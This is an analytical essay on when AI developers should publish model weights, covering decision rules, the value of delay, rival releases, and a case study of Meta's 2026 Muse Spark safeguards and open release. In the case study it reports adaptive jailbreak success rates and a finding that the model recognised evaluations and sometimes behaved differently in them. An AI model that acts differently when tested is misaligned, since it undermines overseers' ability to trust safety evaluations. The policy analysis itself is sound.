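One rule is to publish if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasons this way about models that help people make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them would cause many deaths on average, because defences such as DNA screening are still inadequate.

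A hard ceiling instead forbids any release that raises the chance of catastrophe above a fixed limit, whatever the benefit. A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear. The signatories of the July letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden on critics. *Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing models in tiers based on "demonstrated safety", which puts it on the developer.

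Suppose publishing a model could lead to a pandemic that kills 50 million people. Experts' estimates of the added chance range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundredfold difference.

| Estimate | Added chance a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 10 million | 5 |
| Middle | 1 in 1 million | 50 |
| High | 1 in 100,000 | 500 |

If the three estimates are equally likely to be right, the average is 185 deaths a year, and the average chance of a pandemic is about 3.7 in a million. Let the ceiling be 2 in a million. A developer who bears the burden of proof has to show that the benefits exceed the harm even on the high estimate, while critics who bear it have to show that the harm exceeds the benefits even on the low one. The decision then depends on how many lives a year the open weights would save, for example through medical research:

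| Rule | 100 lives saved | 300 lives saved | 600 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected costs and benefits | Withhold | Publish | Publish |
| Hard ceiling | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Burden on the developer | Withhold | Withhold | Publish |
| Burden on critics | Publish | Publish | Publish |

Comparing expected harms and benefits uses all the evidence, but the result depends heavily on the least certain number. The high estimate accounts for 90 per cent of the expected deaths. If the developer gave it a 10 per cent chance of being right instead of a one-in-three chance, and split the rest equally between the other two estimates, the average would fall from 185 deaths to about 75, and even the model that saves 100 lives would pass the test. A developer who wants to publish could lower that probability without saying anything obviously false.

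A ceiling makes it pointless to exaggerate the benefits, but it can forbid a release that would save far more people than it would kill. It also leaves the choice unclear when every option exceeds it. In the earlier example, the holders of a closed model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seizing power each year, 50 times this ceiling. If the ceiling applies to all catastrophes, it rules out keeping the model closed as well, and the developer has to find a way to restrain the holders or choose the option with the lower total risk.

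When the uncertainty is this wide, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Here the developer can meet that burden only if the weights save more than 500 lives a year, and critics can meet it only if the weights save fewer than five. But if tests showed that the added chance of catastrophe was no higher than 2 in a million, release would cause at most 100 expected deaths a year, and every rule would allow the model that saves 300 lives. That evidence would have to be indirect, such as a very low score in a worst-case test.

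The burden of proof should fall mainly on the developer, who has the model before anyone else and can pay for the tests. Comparing expected harms and benefits is reasonable for cyberattacks with limited damage, because they happen often enough for people to check forecasts against real incidents. For pandemics, a ceiling on risk seems safer, even though it would sometimes sacrifice benefits, because nobody can estimate the probability well enough to rely on expected harm.

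## Irreversibility, delay and what rivals release

A developer can publish a model's weights now, keep them closed for good, or wait, learn more and decide later. Waiting keeps the other two options open, which matters because publishing can't be undone. An ordinary comparison of benefits and expected harm leaves out the value of this flexibility because it considers only the first two options.

### What a permanent choice has to beat

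Economists first studied this problem in decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wild area that nobody could restore, when people would learn more about its value over time. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proves that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Using averages leaves out the planners' chance to act on what they learn later.

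The OECD uses the term quasi-option value, often shortened to option value, for the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Because delay can provide useful information, an irreversible choice has to be better than waiting, not just better than doing nothing.

Suppose a model would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 4 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case misuse would cause harm of 200 a period. The developer will learn whether it is dangerous at the end of period one. Until then, the expected harm is 8 a period (4 per cent of 200), so public use has an expected net benefit of 2 a period.

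| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no recall | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Publish now, and recall the model if it is dangerous | 2 | 9.6 | 11.6 |

The 9.6 is the expected value of a 96 per cent chance of getting 10. Publishing at once would be the best of the three options if the developer could recall the model, but without a recall it is the worst, even though the model's benefits and dangers are the same. The lost 7.6 comes from period two, when there is a 4 per cent chance that the developer knows the model is doing a net harm of 190 and cannot stop it.

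Publishing is better than never publishing if the benefit is more than 8 per period, but it is better than waiting only if the benefit is more than about 15.4.

The answer also depends on the chance of danger. With the original costs and benefits, publishing now is best if that chance is below about 2.6 per cent, and worse than never publishing if it is above 5 per cent. Between those figures, publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is better still. Few estimates of catastrophic risk are good enough to tell 2 per cent from 4, so a developer will often not know whether it is better to publish now or wait.

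### A rival with the same model

The example assumes that nobody else will publish such a model. Suppose instead that a rival has an equal model and will publish it at the start of period two with probability q, whatever anyone has learned by then. (If the rival's model were already public, it would belong in the baseline. Here the developer has to forecast.) If the rival does publish, the world gets both the benefits and the risk, worth 2 on average in period two, and the developer's own caution no longer matters. The value of waiting is then:

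(1 − q) × 9.6 + q × 2 = 9.6 − 7.6q

Publishing now is still worth 4, so it becomes the better choice once q exceeds about 0.74. q can be that high even if each rival is unlikely to publish. If five rivals each have an independent 25 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one will is 76 per cent.

This is a serious argument for publishing, but it fails if the expected harm in a single period is greater than the benefit. If the chance of danger rises from 4 to 6 per cent, the expected harm rises to 12 a period, and each period with the model in public use is worth −2. Publishing now has a total expected value of −4. Waiting has an expected value of −2 even if the rival is certain to publish, because the world avoids the first bad period. For a model like this, no value of q makes it right to publish first. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the expected harm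 could exceed the benefit even at a very small probability, because the harm would be so large.

The argument also holds only if the rival ignores the evidence. If the rival would hold back a model that turned out to be dangerous, waiting is still worth 9.6 no matter how likely the rival is to publish a safe one. A developer that finds something alarming in its worst-case tests therefore has a good reason to tell its competitors.

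Some rivals say they limit what they release. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Moonshot reported that the model scored 81.0 per cent on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the safety measures. Nobody has independently checked these figures, and Moonshot says the restricted model still beat its predecessor. The aim is also ambiguous. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, the aim barely restricts Moonshot, because open models usually trail closed ones.

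Developers who all use the argument from rivals make it true for one another. If two companies have the same model and both wait, the result is worth 9.6. If each believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will publish next period, both will publish now, and the result is worth 4. Each will then seem to have confirmed the other's fears. Yet both would have preferred to wait, and would have done so if each had been confident that the other would too.

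A developer's public commitment to wait is therefore useful if others believe it, because it lowers their estimates of q. Legal limits such as export controls could have a similar effect. A developer should also be suspicious if its own private estimate of q is high, because a company that wants the commercial advantage of releasing first has a motive to believe its rivals are about to release.

### The most optimistic developer decides

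Even developers with no commercial motive would publish too often if each acted alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one agent has to overestimate the benefits. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

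Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that each developer with such a model has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes rises from 41 per cent with five developers to 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty, even though each developer's chance of error stays the same.

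Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of the unilateralist's curse. It resembles publishing weights because a few people could act for everybody, and the rabbits multiplied beyond anyone's control.

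Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage agents from acting alone. The agents could vote, discuss their evidence before acting, or defer to the others' judgement. If five developers, each with a 10 per cent error rate, followed a majority vote, they would publish a harmful model less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent if each decided alone.

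That figure depends on their errors being independent. AI companies use many of the same benchmarks and have similar commercial interests, so they may all make the same mistake, which a vote wouldn't correct. Conformity can also block good releases. If ten developers each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless model, a rule requiring all of them to agree would block it 65 per cent of the time.

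*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a reasonable objection to conformity as a general rule, but it has less force for releasing weights, where one developer's error affects everyone and nobody can correct it afterwards.

A developer can account for the unilateralist's curse without a formal vote. If several others have an equally capable model and none has published the weights, the developer should consider whether they know something it doesn't. Their decision not to publish is weak evidence of danger, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their weights closed to make money. A rival's decision to publish is weak evidence of safety too, since the first company to publish is likely to be one that has underestimated the danger.

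### How far open models are behind

The size of q depends on how soon another open-weight developer could match the model. Several organisations have estimated the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's own estimates, and AISI has made separate estimates for cyber tasks.

| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag |
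|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no steady trend. The gap in AISI's tests narrowed, but the gap in Epoch's general index was slightly wider in May 2026 than in October 2025. Epoch's later figure for cyber tasks comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap in hacking has started to widen again.

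The averages also hide differences between models and tasks. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on short cyber tasks. But on a simulated corporate network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI used fewer simulated networks than short tasks and considers the network results weaker evidence.

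Converting index points into months is also uncertain. Epoch AI describes its average gap of 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, about twice the four-month lag that Epoch reports, so four months is a rough figure.

People disagree about the lag even for a single model. Nathan Lambert (2026) says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026, had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April. That would mean a lag of between four and five months. If Epoch counts its six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release, the model was instead level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

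The lag matters most to a developer whose model is well ahead of every open one. That developer can expect several months to pass before an open-weight rival matches its model, so q is low over that time and the argument from rivals gives it little reason to hurry. But the lag depends on people's choices, and it would fall to zero if a leading closed developer published its best model tomorrow.

Developers whose models are level with other open models face a much higher q. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February. The models scored 148.2 and 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error. If either company had held back its model, the other would have filled the gap almost at once. The argument from rivals is therefore less convincing the more a release would improve on existing open models.

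### The adaptation buffer

The lag also gives other people time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an adaptation buffer, a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can build defences first. She was replying to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

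She objects that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

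There is good evidence that the cost is falling. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, on cyber tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. By the time a dangerous ability is available in open weights, it may also be about 45 times cheaper to use.

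Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems people build and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want societies to also reduce the expected harm from a given level of access, rather than just limit access.

#### In cybersecurity

Toner suggests warning the operators of essential services about the attacks they are likely to face and helping them change how they work. Software companies could build the abilities of the best closed models into widely used security products before attackers have equivalent models. Governments could plan for recovery from a major attack. She stresses that these are illustrations and that she is not an expert on cybersecurity or biosecurity.

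A lag of four to seven months gives defenders little time. In the earlier example of early access, they needed about five months to find and fix flaws, so they may have time for a single round if they start on the first day. They don't have time to replace the old equipment in a power station. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

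Open models have also made part of the patching process more dangerous. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert describes a website that the researchers built with the model's help. Visiting the site in Firefox was enough to let an attacker take files from the user's computer. He notes that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site.

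Kimi K3's poor results on Chrome in July suggested that defenders still had some time to install browser fixes. Epoch's result is from a different browser and kind of task, but it suggests that this time is running out. Software makers can respond by shortening the gap between publishing a fix and sending it to users, which doesn't require a better AI model.

#### In biology

For biology, Toner's examples include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. A government with enough money could buy masks or tighten screening within months, but researchers have tried for decades to make a universal flu vaccine, and a few more months would probably not be enough.

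The length of the buffer is also unclear. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and an equally careful estimate for biological weapons would require testing what people can do in a laboratory with each model. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help of that kind. Some open models now seem to match or exceed the closed models of mid-2025, so this buffer may be over. The United States tightened its rules on DNA orders only after June 2026.

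#### When preparation justifies a delay

Waiting can be worthwhile even if a rival is certain to publish, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm of 300 in period one, when defenders are unprepared, but only 100 in period two. If there is a 4 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 12 in period one and 4 in period two. With a benefit of 10 per period, publishing now is worth −2 in period one and 6 in period two, a total of 4. Waiting avoids the loss in period one and is worth 6, even if the developer learns nothing and the rival publishes in period two.

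But preparation isn't always a reason to wait. If the costs were 200 in the first period and 100 in the second, publishing now would be worth 2 and then 6, for a total of 8, compared with 6 from waiting. If defenders would improve just as fast after publication, delay helps only when the harm in the first period would outweigh the benefit. A large backlog of unfixed software flaws could make the harm that large.

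Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep waiting months or years before releasing open equivalents of the best models, a delay she supports, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that people start preparing earlier. She does not claim that these measures will be enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. AI might also advance so fast that several new threats arrive together.

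### Buying information in stages

The two-period example assumes that the developer learns the truth by waiting. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If people could learn how dangerous open weights are only by publishing them, the developer would learn nothing by waiting. Waiting would then be worth only 2 in the example, so publishing now would be better.

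If r is the chance that the developer learns the truth while it waits, waiting is worth 2 + 7.6r when there is no rival. It beats publishing now if r is more than about 26 per cent. With a rival, the value becomes:

2 + 7.6 × r × (1 − q)

With a 50 per cent chance of learning the truth and a 50 per cent chance of a rival's release, delaying gives 3.9, slightly less than publishing now. The case for delay is therefore much weaker if the developer doesn't plan to run any tests during it.

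*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than most economists had recognised. That case can still fail, for example when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

Staged release can raise r while keeping some of the benefit in the meantime. Suppose a hosted service gives people half the benefit of open weights and causes half the expected harm. It is worth 1 in period one, compared with 2 for open weights. If it reveals whether the model is dangerous, the total is 10.6. If it reveals nothing and the developer then publishes, the total is 3. The developer therefore gives up 1 for a chance to gain up to 7.6, which is worthwhile if that chance is more than about 13 per cent. If the service is sure to reveal whether the model is dangerous, publishing now is the better choice only if the rival is more than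 about 87 per cent likely to publish, rather than 74 per cent.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. Each release was permanent, so OpenAI could apply what it learned only to the sizes it had not yet published. Staged release works best if the misuse of a small model is a good guide to the misuse of a larger one. It can be a poor guide when ability jumps. AISI counts the increase in hacking skill it saw with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 among the largest jumps it has seen.

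Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access in stages. The company, a US developer of open models, lists monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and checks on defenders as possible stages. A developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, then reconsider as new evidence comes in. Hosted fine-tuning seems particularly informative, because the developer can see what customers train into the model and can still stop them. But attackers who know they are being watched may wait for the weights, so a trial that turns up little misuse can understate the risk of releasing them.

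Thinking Machines Lab recognises that each stage also gives more people a chance to misuse the model, and that the stages have to move quickly or defenders will learn outdated lessons. It compared the risk of its own model, Inkling, mainly with that of existing open models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling, and the company fine-tuned it to bring out its worst abilities. Few developers have reported doing this kind of fine-tuning. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

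Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a staged release too, but it probably yielded little information. The company promised the weights "in two weeks after launch", according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, and published them in late August. A stage has option value only if the developer might stop after it, and Z.ai would have had to break a public promise to act on anything alarming its security partners found. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

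A developer that lags behind its rivals can learn some of what it needs to know about misuse from their closed models. Closed models of the same ability may have been in use for months, and the open developer can learn for free from reports of how people misused them. These reports probably understate the danger of releasing weights, because the closed models had safeguards and their owners could ban users.

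Evidence of a release's effects can be slow to appear. In early October 2026, Lambert argued that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and that even an accidental release of Mythos would have been "more or less fine". Later that month, there was a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some people called Black October. Lambert still largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it. Nobody has shown that open models caused the wave, and defenders may have found many of the flaws before attackers did. Still, a calm month was clearly too short a trial, and Z.ai could not have recalled the weights if the results had been worse.

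### When delay does lasting harm

So far, waiting has meant losing only one period's benefits, but some losses from waiting can be permanent. The OECD notes that policy costs, like lost benefits, can be irreversible, and gives the example of equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A start-up that closes because it can't afford a closed model doesn't reopen when the weights are released, and a treatment that researchers find later can't help a patient who has already died.

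Thinking Machines Lab worries that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and run AI will concentrate in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to adapt or govern it. Those laboratories' advantage could grow the longer it lasts. Delay can also cause defenders permanent losses. If an attacker destroys a hospital's records through a flaw that an open model would have found, releasing the model later won't restore the records.

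In the example, delay may reduce the benefit of publishing below 10 if customers have moved to a rival's product by period two. Waiting is still better unless delay permanently cuts the benefit to less than about 4.2, a loss of more than half. Such a loss seems unlikely for most commercial uses, because customers who changed suppliers once can change again. It is more plausible for a model that would soon be obsolete.

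The length of a model's useful life can determine whether it is better to publish now or wait. If the model stays useful for five periods, publishing now is worth 10 and waiting one period is worth 38.4, because the developer has four more periods to benefit from what it learned. If the model is obsolete after one period, publishing now is worth 2 and waiting is worth nothing. New models replace old ones quickly, so a six-month delay could use up much of a model's useful life.

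These costs are a reason to keep delays short and purposeful, more than a reason to publish immediately. Before a delay begins, the developer should decide what it will test, when it will review the results, and which findings would lead it to publish, wait longer or keep the weights closed. If it sets no dates for those decisions, the delay can become permanent without anyone having weighed the benefits people lost.

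## How Meta decided on Muse Spark in 2026

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights closed. On 15 October it published the weights of a later version as Muse Spark Open. Six months of hosted use could have given Meta much of the information that justifies a delay, such as how people tried to misuse the model. Whether the delay helped depends on what Meta tested and the rules it used to judge the results.

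### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Meta's first version of its rules, the 2025 Frontier AI Framework, reserved the top rating, Critical, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A threat scenario is a path that Meta thinks could lead to a catastrophe. In the April 2026 version, the main question is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, though uniquely enabling one is still one way for a model to be rated Critical.

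The two tests can give different answers about the same model, as these invented cases show:

| What the model does | Uniquely enables an attack? | Substantially contributes? |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a small group make a weapon it could not make any other way | Yes | Yes |
| Cuts a year's work to a month for a group that would have succeeded anyway | No | Yes |
| Does the same, but a rival's open model is just as good | No | Probably |
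| Summarises textbooks | No | No |

The "uniquely enable" standard alone covers only the first model to enable a given threat, although the 2025 framework also had lower ratings. The standard also becomes easier to pass as rivals publish more. "Substantially contribute" covers more models but is vaguer, so the result depends more on who applies it.

The answer in the third row is "probably" because Meta compares a model with what people could do without general-purpose AI. Meta lists an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that people could not already bring it about without such AI. A Chinese open model that gives the same help therefore doesn't take an outcome off the list.

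Rivals' models can still affect the decision. Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models from Meta and other companies. When it judges the risk that remains after safeguards, it also considers test results and reported incidents involving other models. A reviewer could use that evidence to argue that a release would change little, even though the list of outcomes doesn't account for other AI.

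### What the April rules required of an open release

Meta normally rates a model's risk before adding safeguards. It then adds them, checks that they work, and rates the remaining risk, which must be "moderate or lower" before deployment. A model with that rating could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario in any plausible deployment. For an open model, those deployments include a private copy that doesn't refuse requests.

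A High rating also requires Meta to tighten access to the weights to prevent theft and tampering, which is hard to reconcile with publishing them. The rules therefore seem to require an open model to receive the moderate rating without relying on refusals, though Meta might read them differently.

The rules also require Meta to publish a new preparedness report, which describes a model's risks and explains why Meta released it, after a large enough change to the model. If Meta fine-tunes a model or gives it new tools, and the change is too small to need a new report, the modified version keeps the original's rating and needs at least equivalent safeguards. Meta also promises to update a report "promptly" when it makes a closed model open.

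The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, and deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Alexandr Wang, whom Meta hired in 2025 when it reorganised its AI laboratories, is the Chief AI Officer. The executive in charge of Meta's AI work therefore also decides whether its products are safe enough to release. Meta later promised to give independent directors authority over safety criteria, which could correct some of this, but eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* describes the promise as applying to future releases.

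### The biological results in April

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. That delay does limited damage for a hosted model, because Meta could have withdrawn the model if outsiders had found a serious mistake in the report.

Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 49.5. Experts had averaged 22 per cent on portions of that test. On ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols, Muse Spark scored 87.3 per cent, above the 54 per cent that OpenAI had used as its expert baseline for gpt-oss. It was weaker with biological design tools, averaging 46.2 per cent compared with 58.5 for GPT-5.4.

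Meta also tested what it calls high-risk bottlenecks, abilities that could help somebody use a chemical or biological agent in the real world. It compared Muse Spark with three open models that it did not name. The figures are percentages:

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
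| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on operational execution. Muse Spark had a clear lead only on chemical threats. The zeros may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, as OpenAI's near-zero score for the published gpt-oss did. Meta's scorecard results are for Muse Spark "as-is", so they don't show how the model could have performed if an attacker had trained it further.

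Meta concluded from these and other tests that it was "unable to rule out" that the model could contribute materially to a catastrophe, so it rated the model High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. This was a cautious way to decide, because Meta did not require proof that the model was dangerous.

### Safeguards that worked only on Meta's servers

Meta brought the rating down to "moderate or lower" with three kinds of safeguard. It trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, set up ways to detect and deter people who kept making them, and monitored users' behaviour over long periods.

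In Meta's tests, the deployed system refused 98.0 per cent of the requests on BioTIER, a biological test, and 99.4 per cent of requests about chemical agents. Both figures are well above the 80 per cent that Meta suggests in its framework for dangerous biology questions. But the deployed system included whatever protections surrounded the model, so the model might refuse less often if someone ran the weights alone.

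Even with a 2 per cent failure rate, a persistent attacker may eventually get an answer. If each of 50 requests had an independent 2 per cent chance of being answered, the chance of at least one answer would be about 64 per cent. Meta might notice the repeated attempts if the model ran on its servers, but not if it ran on the attacker's own computer.

More skilful attacks succeeded more often: on a general test of disallowed requests, automated attackers that adapted their approach over several messages succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time with Muse Spark, compared with 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The test covers much more than biology, so it doesn't measure how often someone would have obtained help with a weapon, but the results do suggest that detection and monitoring were necessary.

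The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Meta's follow-up found that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of those three tested for dangerous abilities. Even without misalignment, a model that has learned what tests look like might refuse more carefully in a test than in ordinary use.

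Cyberattacks were much less of a concern. Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of the challenges in CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, on the first attempt, compared with 93.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed none of the scenarios in a harder test, CyScenarioBench. It was relatively strong at social engineering, the manipulation of people, scoring 57.3 per cent compared with 54.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the best of three open models. Social engineering is relevant to the fraud outcome on Meta's list, but Meta still rated the cyber risk moderate or lower.

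Keeping the weights closed was the right decision under Meta's own rules. Biology and chemistry risks were the obstacle to releasing them, and two of the three safeguards would have been lost once someone downloaded the weights. Meta also said in April that it had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The effect of such filtering remains after a download, but the model still scored high enough to be rated High.

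Meta's reasons for the decision are less well documented than its test results. PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns* attributes the decision to possible chemical and biological misuse. The article is a machine-written summary of a single source, so it is weak evidence of Meta's motives, though it is consistent with the High rating. Commercial reasons would also have favored a closed release, because Meta had spent heavily to catch up with its rivals. *Life After Llama* reports that the closed release worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Meta's earlier open models.

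### Wider access from June to October

Meta then widened access to the Muse models in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta's own assistant |
| June | Muse Spark Contemplating | Meta's own assistant |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | API for outside developers |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision announced on the weights |
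| 13 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, from version 1.2 | Open weights |

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the safeguards built for Muse Spark were still adequate for use in Meta's assistant. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers a larger change, since outside developers could now connect the model to their own software and let it use tools. Meta says version 1.1 also performed better in various domains.

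This sequence resembles a staged release. Meta's April rules require preparedness reports to include evidence of risks from earlier deployments. If Meta publishes that evidence for Muse Spark Open, outsiders could judge how much the company learned from waiting.

Muse Glimmer was the first open model in the family. According to Hugging Face (2026), Meta distilled it from Muse, meaning that Meta trained the smaller model to reproduce what the larger one does. It has 30 billion parameters, few enough for people to run it on their own machines, and its licence lets them use it freely. A model of that size will usually know less than a large one, but distillation is meant to pass on abilities, so its size alone doesn't show that it was safe to publish. The relevant evidence would be a test of how much a modified copy can help with biology.

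Meta announced on the same day that it would also open Muse Spark 1.2. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that the company promised the weights within the next few weeks. Meta released them more than nine weeks later. It may have spent the extra time on safety work, adapting the model to new hardware, or both.

Meta left itself more freedom to decide than Z.ai had with GLM-5.3, but it would still have had to break a public promise if it had got a bad test result in September.

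Meta was less definite about the next version. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would not say whether it would release the weights of version 1.3, which leaves it free to decide later.

### What Meta published in October

Meta built Muse Spark Open for programming and long tasks carried out by agents. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) discusses safety only briefly. Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and says that the results show strong safeguards and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It refers readers to the model card, published with the weights, for detailed results, and promised a full evaluation report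 "soon".

That order is harder to defend now than in April, when Meta could still have withdrawn the model. In its April rules, Meta promises a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which allows some delay. A company should publish the complete evidence before it releases a model's weights.

In the announcement, Meta also names a different framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It links to a companion post, *Developing capable models responsibly*, for both the framework and the risks particular to open weights. The announcement itself doesn't include whether or how the thresholds differ from April's. It also doesn't include the model's rating before safeguards, which was the basis for keeping the first Muse Spark closed.

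### Four explanations for the change

Meta published the weights of version 1.2, which had extra safety training, so the open model is not the one it rated in April. That difference is documented, but the new versions were meant to be more capable, and nothing in the announcement suggests that version 1.2 contains less knowledge of biology than the original.

Extra safety training probably reduces casual misuse. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* says the training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when people run it without outside guardrails. For example, the model should refuse a teenager who downloads it and asks how to make a nerve agent.

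The model's refusals are much weaker protection against someone prepared to retrain it, and Meta made retraining easier for everyone. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the model came with software support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI had used to imitate an attacker. Honest developers need these tools, so providing them was reasonable, but Meta should therefore have assumed that the refusals would not last.

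The most reassuring explanation would be that Meta removed dangerous knowledge from the model, because an attacker would then have to teach the model what it lacked. In the announcement, Meta mentions safety training after the main training but doesn't claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from this version. If Meta did remove it, comparing the biological scores of versions 1.0 and 1.2 would show this.

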